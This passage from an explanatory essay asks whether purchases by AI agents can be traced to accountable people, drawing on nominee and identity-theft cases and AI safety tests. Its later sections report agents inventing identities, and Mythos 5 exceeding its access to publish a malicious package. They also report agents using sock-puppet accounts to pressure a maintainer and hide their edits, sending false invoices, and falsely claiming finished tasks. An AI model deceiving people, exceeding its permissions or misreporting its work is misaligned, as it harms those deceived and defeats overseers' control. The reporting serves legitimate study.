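So either Manfred's application named a human, or it contained a false statement. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, reaches much the same conclusion despite its enthusiasm for the project. If the form named Conder or another person, that person was the controller on record, and Manfred did the paperwork. If it named Manfred, the IRS could treat the application as inaccurate.

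The bank account raises the same problem, because the bank had to verify the company's large owners and one human manager. BlockEden.xyz says the account is in the company's name and that Manfred supplied the required information. Both claims could be true even if Manfred is neither the customer nor the owner, because a program can type in a human's details. ClawBank itself said the company works within existing American rules, "with ownership and tax rules still applying where required", which is hard to reconcile with an agent that needs nobody's permission.

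Meow is more explicit that the accounts its customers' agents open depend on a human. It sends the identity checks to a human beneficial owner, according to its *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible*. It also encourages customers to form a separate LLC for each agent. The customer chooses the company's type, state and name, identifies a beneficial owner, and verifies that person's identity through Plaid. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* claims that the LLC, bank account and company card are ready about fifteen minutes later. Meow mainly argues that a separate LLC limits the damage one agent can do to the rest of the business. That limit could also leave a seller unpaid if the LLC has little money.

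Much about Manfred remains unverified. BlockEden.xyz, Griffin and TodayOnChain don't name the bank, the state that registered the company, its owner or its responsible party. Griffin calls it a corporation, while BlockEden.xyz calls it an LLC. BlockEden.xyz says no human signed the founding documents, but Rentier Digital, a blog that also presents the event as a breakthrough, says Conder "filled a form". Manfred was supposed to start trading crypto around the end of May, so at the time of the announcement it had not yet shown it could earn anything. The state registration and the EIN application would answer most of these questions, but the IRS keeps applications confidential.

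Manfred may have shown that an agent can do nearly all the work of setting up a small business. BlockEden.xyz contrasts this with decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which participants usually govern by voting with crypto tokens. DAOs have had trouble deciding who should sign bank forms or answer a lawsuit. A company with one controller avoids that trouble only because there is one human to name. In 2023 an American regulator won a default judgment against a DAO called Ooki that treated it as a "person" that could be held liable, even though it had no conventional company.

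### Who keeps a record of the owners

American companies had been exempt from reporting their owners to the federal government for more than a year when BlockEden.xyz suggested that Manfred's company would have to do so. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a state still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners.

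After the change, anyone trying to identify a company's owners has to rely on other records. The IRS has the name of a responsible party if the company has applied for an EIN, but this may be an officer who owns none of it. A bank has a record of the owners only if the company has an account there. State registration often reveals even less. Delaware, for example, doesn't require an LLC to list its members when it forms.

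A wallet makes this gap more serious because a company that holds only USDC may never need a bank, so no bank would ask who owns it. If the company orders a pump, the seller may be able to confirm in a state register that it exists. But the register might lead only to a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company and may do so for thousands of others.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

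Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI systems in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. These laws prevent an AI system from owning the wallet or the pump in its own name. But Bayern's method doesn't require the system to be a legal person, so a ban on AI personhood alone wouldn't clearly block his method.

A bill in Ohio, where Conder's software company is based, would go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company and void any such appointment. It would also prohibit them from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI system earned would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation".

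That phrase could describe three different parties. If the workshop's agent earned $200 by writing blog posts, the AI company that developed it and the workshop that deployed it could both claim the money, and the bill doesn't rank their claims. The bill is clearer about who is responsible for harm. The owner or user who directed the AI would be responsible, while a developer could be liable for a defect. Someone with a claim could also pursue a parent company that deliberately gave its AI subsidiary too little money to pay for damage. This would address one danger of giving every agent its own LLC, at least if the claimant could prove the underfunding was deliberate.

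The bill has made little progress. A House committee held hearings on October 21, November 4 and November 13, 2025, according to the Ohio Legislature. The committee had not sent the bill to the full House by April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, and the House's *Technology and Innovation* page still listed no vote in August. TechNet, a technology industry group, testified against the bill. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the committee, Fox News reports, so opposition from the chairman doesn't explain the delay. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026.

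Even if Ohio's bill passes, the state will have limited power over companies formed elsewhere. American courts generally decide who may run a company under the law of the state where it is registered. An Ohio business could therefore register its AI-run company in Delaware if that state adopts its proposed trial. LoPucki predicted this kind of competition between states, though so far it consists of one unpassed bill and one proposed trial.

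Enforcement would also be difficult within Ohio. The bill would make it illegal for an agent to control a wallet, but the blockchain would still accept the agent's signature. A company could comply on paper by appointing a human manager who approves whatever the agent proposes. The state could punish that manager if it found out, but the bank and the tax office would already have the human name they require.

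## Who answers when the identity is lent or rented?

A human manager who signs whatever an AI agent proposes is lending the agent an identity. A lent identity belongs to a real person or firm that lets somebody else use it, for free or for a fee. The name is genuine, so the records behind a purchase lead to a real person, but that person may have agreed to the use of their name without choosing what to buy.

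Lenders differ in how much they know. The workshop's owner knows her agent and roughly what it is for, but she may have stopped reading its orders. Someone who rents out a bank account knows that a stranger is using it, though perhaps not why. A company nominee, who holds a post such as director on another person's behalf, may know little beyond the fee. (A worker hired to collect one parcel may know just as little, but usually doesn't put a name to the order.)

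### The user who stops watching

Suppose the workshop's owner tells her agent to keep the machines supplied and gives it the company card. She checks every order for two months, finds them all sensible and stops checking. In the fifth month the agent buys $6,000 of cutting fluid, which the workshop has no room to store. Her name is on the card, the order and the delivery, and most people would probably say it was her fault.

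*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives reason to hesitate, because blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had limited control over it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The blame protects the system, because people continue to think that the technology is sound and the human was at fault.

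One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, leaving two junior pilots in control who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the way the aircraft gave feedback, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

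Elish points out that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, by that standard only the pilot can have failed, even though research has found that people generally pay less attention as more is automated.

A shopping agent could meet a similar standard by emailing its owner ten minutes before each order. If she is busy and misses the email, the log will still record that she had a chance to object. Bank terms that treat everything an agent does as authorised don't require any notice.

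The comparison with pilots is limited because Elish is writing about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and her pilots did not choose the aircraft's design. The workshop's owner chose the agent, benefits from it and could have put a $400 limit on the card. It seems fair to blame her for not setting a limit, but less fair to blame her for missing one bad order among two hundred, since reading them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

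The nearest human doesn't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated to the technician that it had given no dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. An agent's user might also escape blame if the same error affected hundreds of customers and somebody compared their cases. But an owner with a shed full of cutting fluid has only her own case, and the log that might clear her may belong to the company that supplied the agent.

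Even so, she comes close to being an accountable principal. She is easy to trace, she allowed the agent to shop for her, and she can stop it by cancelling the card.

### Renting out a name and an address

The best precedent for paid identity lending comes from employment. United Nations and American sanctions bar North Korea from doing business with American companies, so North Korean IT workers take remote jobs with them under American names to earn money for their government. Employers normally mail a laptop to a new employee's home, so the workers need people in the United States to receive the laptops and keep them online. Prosecutors call a house that hosts many of these laptops a laptop farm.

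In March 2026, prosecutors announced the sentences of three men who had lent their identities to overseas workers. Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay let the workers apply for jobs and open bank accounts in the men's names and use laptops at the men's addresses, according to the Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. The applications got through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, yet the employers still didn't learn who would be doing the work.

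Travis, a soldier at the time, received at least $51,397, Salazar at least $4,500 and Phagnasay at least $3,450. The employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, most of which went overseas. A federal judge sentenced Travis to 12 months in prison and ordered the three men to forfeit sums that together roughly equal the salaries. Phagnasay's share was $681,926, almost 200 times what he is known to have earned. If he can't pay, the government won't recover the full amount.

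Christina Chapman of Arizona ran a much larger operation, but mainly lent her address and bank accounts. The workers used other people's names, and 68 of the identities were stolen. *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (Apostol, 2025) says her scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) says she helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. She received their wages and sent money abroad. She also shipped 49 laptops and other devices overseas, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

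Investigators searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. She had kept notes matching each machine to an employer and an identity. She pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy, aggravated identity theft and a money laundering conspiracy, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. She also had to forfeit $284,555.92 that was due to go to the North Koreans and pay a judgment of $176,850, which, according to Fortune (2025), was her fee for helping them.

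Erick Ntekereze Prince's scheme lasted longer, from about June 2020 to August 2024. The Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes how Prince used his company, Taggcar, to supply "certified" IT workers he knew were abroad. He also hosted their laptops at homes in New York. In May 2026, a judge sentenced him to 18 months. Of the four people charged with him, one was awaiting trial, one was in Dutch custody awaiting extradition, and two North Koreans, Jin Sung-il and Pak Jin-Song, were fugitives. Matthew Knoot of Nashville, who ran a separate laptop farm for about a year, also got 18 months.

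These cases give some idea of what it costs to rent an identity:

| Lender | What the lender received | What the scheme brought in | Lender's share | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | $176,850 | More than $17 million | About 1% | 102 months |
| Prince | $89,000 | More than $943,000 | About 9% | 18 months |
| Knoot | $15,100 | More than $250,000 | About 6% | 18 months |
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | At least $59,347 | About $1.28 million | About 5% | 12 months for Travis |

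The shares are rough estimates, because Prince's co-defendants helped bring in the salaries compared with his fee, and some lenders may have received more than prosecutors could prove. But none of them seems to have demanded even a tenth of the proceeds for risking prison.

Most of the people American courts have punished for North Korean IT worker schemes lived in the United States, where the laptops were kept. The National Law Review's *DOJ's Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026) reports that Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, whose scheme placed workers at more than 100 companies, were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in April 2026. Investigators have sometimes reached people abroad. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities to the workers, received 60 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

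The workers themselves have mostly stayed out of reach. In 2025 SecurityWeek put their number at roughly 3,000 abroad and another 1,000 inside North Korea, with illicit revenue of $250 million to $600 million a year. Chapman's scheme, which prosecutors considered one of the largest they had charged, averaged less than $6 million a year, which would be about 1 or 2 per cent of that revenue.

### What carries over to AI agents

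The hidden principals in these cases were human, and no AI agent recruited the people who lent their identities. The cases are therefore evidence about identity lending, but not about what AI agents will do.

The weakness in the checks carries over to AI agents. A bank that verified Travis could not have known whether he would hand the account to a worker overseas or to software. A pump can be delivered to a lender's house as easily as a laptop can. The cases apply most directly if a person hides behind a lender and uses an AI agent only to do the shopping, because there is still a person behind the lender to look for.

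The employers paid wages into accounts that investigators could examine, and the money then moved on towards the people who wanted it. When someone buys goods, money moves in the opposite direction. If a lender's account pays for a pump, investigators have to trace who supplied the $400, which can be much harder if it came from a crypto wallet.

Someone who lends an identity to an AI agent may also have committed no crime. The workers and their helpers deceived employers who cared a great deal about whom they hired. A pump seller usually doesn't care who wants the pump, so someone who rents an account to an agent for lawful purchases might only be breaking the bank's terms. Travis and the other two men pleaded guilty to conspiracy, which requires an agreement with another person. A lender who dealt only with an AI agent probably could not be guilty of conspiracy, although prosecutors could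 charge him with fraud if he knowingly took part in it.

An agent might be able to use many more lenders than a human could. Each North Korean worker has only so many hours for interviews and jobs, whereas an agent could correspond with hundreds of lenders at once. But the agent would also be easier to cheat, because without a human behind it, it could not sue a lender who kept the money or the pump. The threat of losing future fees might keep some lenders honest, as it may have with Chapman.

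Prosecutors can indict a hidden human, offer a reward for him and arrest him if he travels, but they can't arrest an AI agent. If the lender's messages lead to the company that runs the model or the server, though, that company can shut the agent down within minutes. Jin and Pak are still at large more than a year after their indictment.

### The director who knows nothing

A company can hide a principal more thoroughly than a rented bank account can, because the person named in its records may never have dealt with the principal. Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Signatures for Sale*, define a nominee as a person who holds a role in a company as a stand-in for whoever really controls or owns it. They think most nominee arrangements are legal and harmless. For example, some countries require a resident director, so a foreign owner has to find one.

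Other nominees are paid only for their signatures. Leticia Montoya, an employee of the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, served as a director of tens of thousands of companies. The firm charged clients $150 a year for a nominee director and paid her $6,000 a year in total. A Canadian woman who received $100 for each of about 200 directorships told lawyers in a New York case that she did "literally nothing more" than sign papers. Private agreements usually return control of the company to the real owner.

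If an AI agent ran such a company, the official documents might look no different. The nominee would not know whether a person or software was sending the instructions, and would have no reason to ask. Banks must identify a company's real owners, but a provider in Vanuatu offered Nielson and Sharman's researchers a stand-in for the owner too, for about $2,800 plus 0.5 per cent of the money passing through the account.

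In December 2009 the authorities in Bangkok searched a plane flying from North Korea to Iran and found explosives and rocket-propelled grenades. SP Trading, a New Zealand company, had leased the plane. The company's only director was Lu Zhang, a recent immigrant. GT Group, a company-formation business, paid her $15 a signature. A New Zealand court convicted her on 74 counts of giving false information on company forms but imposed no penalty. Findley, Nielson and Sharman write in *Global Shell Games* (2014) that she was clearly unaware of any other crime. Nobody at GT Group faced charges for concealing who had arranged the shipment.

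The case closest to an ordinary purchase involved ammonium nitrate, which is used in commercial explosives. A Mozambican company ordered a shipment through Savaro Limited, a British company. The cargo never reached Mozambique but sat in the port of Beirut for years until August 2020, when it exploded and killed more than 200 people. Britain's public register of company owners listed Marina Psyllou, who lived in Cyprus, as Savaro's owner. She told journalists that she was only a nominee. British law doesn't allow a nominee to stand in for the owner on this register, but Nielson and Sharman thought that the authorities were very unlikely to penalise her and that whoever was behind the shipment would probably face no consequences.

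### How often providers ask who the customer is

These cases are notorious, so they can't show how easy it usually is to get a company that conceals its owner. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this in a field experiment around 2011, reported in *Global Shell Games*, an earlier report with the same title as the book. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 businesses that form companies, in 182 countries. Each email asked to set up a company, stressed confidentiality, and asked what identity documents the customer would have to provide.

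The researchers varied the emails at random, as in a drug trial. In the baseline version, the customer came from a country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In other versions, the customer came from a highly corrupt country and worked in government procurement, or came from a country that people associate with terrorism and worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned the international rules or penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

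International standards require that authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if it demanded a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the providers that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none. If unanswered emails are included, a customer would have had to approach about 12 providers on average to get an offer that required no documents.

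American providers did especially badly. In the separate US sample, 41.5 per cent of those that replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Only 10 of 1,722 met the full standard. Providers in tax havens were significantly more careful than those in rich countries such as Britain and the United States. *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article by Allred, Findley and colleagues from the same project, also reports that firms in rich countries complied less often than firms in tax havens or developing countries.

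Providers were no more likely to comply when emails mentioned penalties. When customers offered extra money, the share of emails that drew a demand for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent. The share that drew an offer requiring no documents also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 per cent, so the money may have made some providers suspicious.

All these figures describe offers. The researchers didn't complete the purchases, and some providers might have asked for a passport before finishing the paperwork.

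*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. The share of approaches that drew an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent, and the share meeting the full standard fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so the researchers treat the apparent decline in compliance as tentative. They are more confident that the rules had not become more effective, despite a decade of new laws on company ownership.

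In emails from the same period, Nielson and Sharman found that 14 per cent of providers willing to do business suggested a nominee or something similar before the customer asked.

A company that wants to hold dollars still needs a bank. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) tested whether banks look harder at suspicious customers by using real shell companies to ask banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies looked innocuous, and others suggested corruption, tax evasion or terrorist financing. The banks barely distinguished between them in how often they replied, offered an account or properly identified the owners. The results don't show that banks would open accounts without identification, but they suggest that banks follow routines instead of judging risk case by case. A nominee can satisfy a routine passport check with their own passport.

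### Does punishing the lender help?

Someone defending the weak claim, that the paperwork for every purchase names some legal person, could accept all of this and still argue that a real name is very valuable. A lender has a home, a bank balance and a family. The police can find her, search her house, take the equipment and offer her a shorter sentence if she explains who paid her. Even if she directed nothing, the hidden principal can't receive goods without somebody like her, and each conviction makes the next lender harder to recruit because other people will read about the sentence. An FBI official made this point after Chapman's sentencing, saying that even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens".

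Finding lenders seems feasible, although it can be slow. By July 2025 the American authorities had disrupted 29 laptop farms, according to SecurityWeek, but Chapman operated for three years and Prince for four. Once investigators had found Chapman, they could also seize her laptops, which cut off every worker who was using one, whether or not anybody knew the worker's name. An AI agent that relied on one person's garage for its deliveries would be vulnerable in the same way.

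Getting lenders to talk has been less reliable. Knoot lied to investigators after the FBI searched his home, and he destroyed evidence. Prince's indictment does name two North Koreans, but neither had been caught when he was sentenced. Lu Zhang could tell the police who paid her for signatures, but not who had wanted the weapons. A lender who had dealt only with an AI agent might be able to give investigators an email address and a record of payments, which would help if a company could match them to a customer.

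It is too early to tell whether the American sentences deter anyone. Chapman, Knoot and Prince had all stopped by August 2024, almost a year before Chapman was sentenced to 102 months, so their cases can't show how people respond to a sentence like hers. Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months, which may reflect more prosecutions rather than more crime. The company-formation experiment is discouraging because warning providers about penalties had no effect, but the warnings came in an email from a customer, and providers had little reason to expect the police to investigate.

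New Zealand offers better evidence that deterrence can work. After the SP Trading scandal, it required every company to have a real person living in the country (or, in limited cases, in Australia) as a director. It also set up a 17-member team to check on the businesses that form companies. When Nielson and Sharman formed a company there in 2018, they found that local providers would no longer act as nominees because of the liability they would bear. Criminal use of New Zealand companies seems to have fallen significantly, even though the changes affected less than 1 per cent of the companies on the register. It is hard to say which reform mattered most, because several happened together. By contrast, in the Savaro case, Britain had a register of owners and a rule against false entries, but it rarely enforced the rule, and the company's named owner lived abroad.

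Punishment also depends on what the lender knew. Many of the laptop farmers, who knew they were deceiving employers, went to prison, while Lu Zhang, who knew almost nothing, went free. Hidden principals therefore have good reason to look for lenders who ask no questions, and lenders have good reason not to ask. A nominee director still has a director's legal duties, so a government could remove that incentive by enforcing those duties against people who sign without checking. But if it applied the same principle to everyone whose account an AI agent uses, it would also hold liable the workshop's owner, who had only stopped reading her agent's emails.

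## What happens when the identity is stolen or invented?

The threat of prison may discourage people from acting as nominees, who agree to sign company forms, sometimes without reading them. But a buyer who steals or invents an identity doesn't need anyone's consent. The victim of a theft may not find out for months, and an invented identity has no real owner to notice its use.

### Where the records lead

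Suppose a thief learns the workshop's password for the pump seller's website, changes the delivery address and orders a $400 pump on the workshop's account. Whether he places the order himself or has an AI agent do it, the seller's records lead to the workshop's owner. The purchase is traceable because she is a real person, but it isn't attributable to her because she neither directed nor allowed it. She may still have to pay if she notices too late, since refund rights protect businesses less than consumers. She can at least prevent a second order by changing the password. The former apprentice whose old login the workshop's agent used was in a similar position, although no thief was involved.

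A thief can also open a new account in the owner's name. He applies to a bank where she has never been a customer and gives her name, birth date and taxpayer number, but his own email address. This leaves her worse off than a hijacking would, because she has no password to change, the statements go to him, and she may first hear of the account when a debt collector phones. She must then persuade the bank that she didn't open the account, even though its file contains her correct details.

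If the buyer invents a person, the records name someone who doesn't exist. This is called a synthetic identity, and it often combines real and false details, such as a genuine taxpayer number and a made-up name. An investigator who traced the number would reach someone who had never heard of the account. No court can order the invented customer to pay, so the bank or the seller bears any loss.

| | Hijacked account | New account in a stolen name | Account for an invented person |
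|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Yes, but to a victim | Yes, but to a victim | No |
| Attributable | No | No | No |
| Answerable | Sometimes, if the victim reports it too late | Rarely, once the victim shows that the account isn't hers | No |
| Who probably notices first | The account's owner | The lender, or the victim when a bill arrives | The lender or seller, if nobody pays |

When a bank opens an account, it has to check whether the customer exists and whether the applicant is really that customer. An invented person should fail the first check, and a thief using a stolen name should fail the second. Someone who hijacks an existing account faces neither check, because the bank completed both when the real owner joined. Stricter checks on new accounts therefore wouldn't stop hijackers, and they might encourage other thieves to hijack accounts instead of opening them.

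The differences also make these cases hard to count. Victims of hijackings and stolen names have a reason to complain, so complaints to banks and governments should include many of these cases. An invented person can't complain, so the lender may record an ordinary bad debt if the account holder stops paying, and probably nobody will count the case if the account holder pays every bill. A count of identity-theft complaints therefore can't show how many purchases are made in the name of someone who doesn't exist.

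### A simulated identity check

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has examined whether agents could pass an identity check by themselves. Its *RepliBench* tests cover the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. AISI identified four: getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping control of the computers for long periods. It wrote 20 families of tasks to measure these skills, but gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

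For the identity check, one of the tasks about acquiring resources, the agent had to produce a picture of a fabricated identity document and a matching selfie that would fool a simple KYC system. AISI included the task because a rogue agent that could do this might gain access to ordinary financial services. Other tasks included signing up for a cloud-computing account, with simulated email and text-message verification, and creating a bitcoin wallet and sending a payment from it. AISI simulated outside services where possible, so the agents weren't applying to real banks.

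In the first published results, which covered seven models, the agents failed the identity check completely. They handled cryptocurrency and navigated cloud providers' websites well, and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. AISI concluded that agents without human helpers would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system.

The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of the 20. AISI measured pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is sensible if an agent can keep trying but generous if it has only one chance, because a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time would score just over 50 per cent if its attempts are independent.

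Failing ten times also doesn't prove that an agent could never succeed. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at each attempt would fail all ten independent attempts about 60 per cent of the time. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation when seven models each fail ten times, because with the same chance of success, all 70 attempts would fail less than 3 per cent of the time.

Some failures in RepliBench had causes other than a lack of skill. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they hadn't begun, refuse to continue once they noticed the simulation, and skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. A model with less safety training might have done better. The simulated check was also simple. A real bank can compare an application with a credit bureau's records and watch the account afterwards, even if the applicant's picture is convincing.

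AISI expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially because better image generators had come out since its tests. It retested the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 and found that several of the skills needed for self-replication were improving, though only in controlled, simplified environments. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, a summary of AISI's findings, lists passing identity checks among the tasks at which models were having more success.

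The success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The tests cover many skills, so models didn't necessarily pass 60 per cent of identity checks. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, and had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. But these results are from 2025, and newer models caused trouble in AISI's tests the following summer.

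RepliBench also can't show how often real banks accept AI-made documents or faces, because it tests agents against one simulated bank. A tester could measure this by submitting a known number of false applications to identity checks in live use and counting how many pass. Ideally, the tester would not sell identity checks.

### Agents that made people up

Agents have invented identities without being told to, though most of the evidence comes from tests. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Paras Chopra describes an informal experiment in which he told agents to make money "by any means necessary" or die when they ran out of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The agents could use email, web search and a bitcoin wallet, but another AI model made up all the responses, so nothing they did reached the real internet.

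Chopra reports on two runs, neither of which earned anything. In one, an agent with a budget of a million tokens applied to a platform for online workers that asked for its real name and identity. It supplied an invented name, birth date, American address, phone number and education. It also applied for a $120 spreadsheet job and claimed experience it couldn't support. In the other run, an agent that had been told it had only 10,000 tokens left refused to cheat, writing that it would "rather die honest at 418 tokens than rich by breaking verification systems."

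Two runs are too few to show whether the larger budget caused the difference. Both agents also concluded early that they were in a simulation, so the one that lied may have been treating the exercise as a game. In another run, Chopra added a statement that the world was real, but the agent became suspicious of that too.

During tests, agents have created accounts on the open internet that other people had to deal with. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In one case, the model Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, a public catalogue of software for the Python programming language, and published a malicious package there. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a set-up error gave it a connection.

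Mythos 5 had much more trouble getting the account than planning the attack. Inc. Russia reports that about 150 of the transcript's 1,022 pages cover its struggles with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. It failed repeatedly before it succeeded. PyPI removed the package after about 90 minutes, by which time 15 outside systems had installed it. CAPTCHAs are a much weaker barrier than a bank's check because they are meant to establish only that the applicant is human, not who the applicant is.

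A more elaborate deception came to light the following month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Seventeen of these came from 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

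In the worst case, which lasted 34.5 hours, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. One false account claimed to have reviewed the code, and another thanked it for the independent review, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. The maintainer refused. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

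Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that after GitHub suspended the accounts, an agent appealed while posing as a human. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent registered accounts with six providers of internet services, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI does not report that any agent bought goods or passed a bank's identity check.

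AISI's set-up made this behaviour more likely. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its intended scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI can't say exactly when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It found no real-world harm from the behaviour and no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time in simulations.

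The false accounts fail all three tests of accountability if we consider only GitHub's records. The maintainer could not have learned from the account names that AISI, a British government institute, was running the agent. But AISI had the agent's logs, and it ended every run within about an hour of the security alert. It had also set the task and allowed the internet access, so the agent's behaviour was attributable to it in the same loose sense that the unwanted compressor was attributable to the workshop's owner. GitHub and the people the agent had contacted learned the truth because AISI told them, which a principal with something to hide would have had good reason not to do.

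An agent doesn't need a false identity to deceive people. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The experimenters immediately voided the invoices and disabled the accounts. They could do this because they had set up the arrangement and knew which agent was doing what.

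None of the seven earned any revenue. The agent in an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, also brought in no new revenue in 24 hours, even though the experimenters had given it a working iPhone app, a bank account with $250 and a virtual card with $100. These trials were short, but they suggest that identity checks aren't the only obstacle to agents supporting themselves, because an agent with a bank account still needs something that people want to buy.

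### A hundred applications

Even a good identity check makes mistakes, and software can apply again and again. Suppose a bank's check stops 95 per cent of false applications, a figure chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. A single false application has a 5 per cent chance of getting through. If somebody sends 100 and each has an independent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

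1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994, or 99.4 per cent

The probability passes 50 per cent at the fourteenth application. A better check needs more attempts to defeat it, but enough attempts will probably succeed eventually:

| Share of false applications the check stops | Chance that at least 1 of 10 gets through | At least 1 of 100 | At least 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
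| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If the bank received 100 fraudulent applications, it would need a check that stopped about 99.95 per cent of such applications to keep the risk of accepting any of them to 5 per cent.

Real applications aren't independent, though, because the same forger tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose the check never catches 1 forger in 20 and always catches the rest. If all the forgers apply equally often, the check still stops 95 per cent of false applications. But a forger who applies 100 times now has only a 5 per cent chance of getting any account, because all 100 applications get the same result. A forger who succeeds gets 100 accounts, so the bank opens as many false accounts on average as before, but they all belong to a few people.

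AI agents may be closer to this second version than to the first. A hundred copies of one model are likely to produce documents with similar flaws, so they are more like one forger applying 100 times than 100 different forgers. But agents can change their approach after a failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Mythos 5 got its PyPI account after many rejections. In AISI's exercise, one success was enough for several agents, because one agent left accounts and instructions for others, and later agents found and used them.

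Banks can make repeated attempts harder by looking for signals that link them, such as the same device, photograph or delivery address. If a bank recognises that several applications come from the same person and blocks him after the fifth, his chance of success falls from 99.4 to about 23 per cent. That is a bigger improvement than raising the check's accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent and allowing all 100 applications. But if 20 banks each allow five attempts and don't share information, he can still make 100 attempts.

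Linking applications can hurt honest customers. If the workshop and the two other firms in its building all apply for accounts from the same office computer, they might look like one fraudster using three names. Stricter document checks can also reject honest applicants. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 honest applications and 100 false ones, and its check rejects 2 per cent of the honest ones and 95 per cent of the false ones. It would turn away 200 honest customers to stop 95 false applications, so a bank that wants new business has a reason to make its check less strict than it could.

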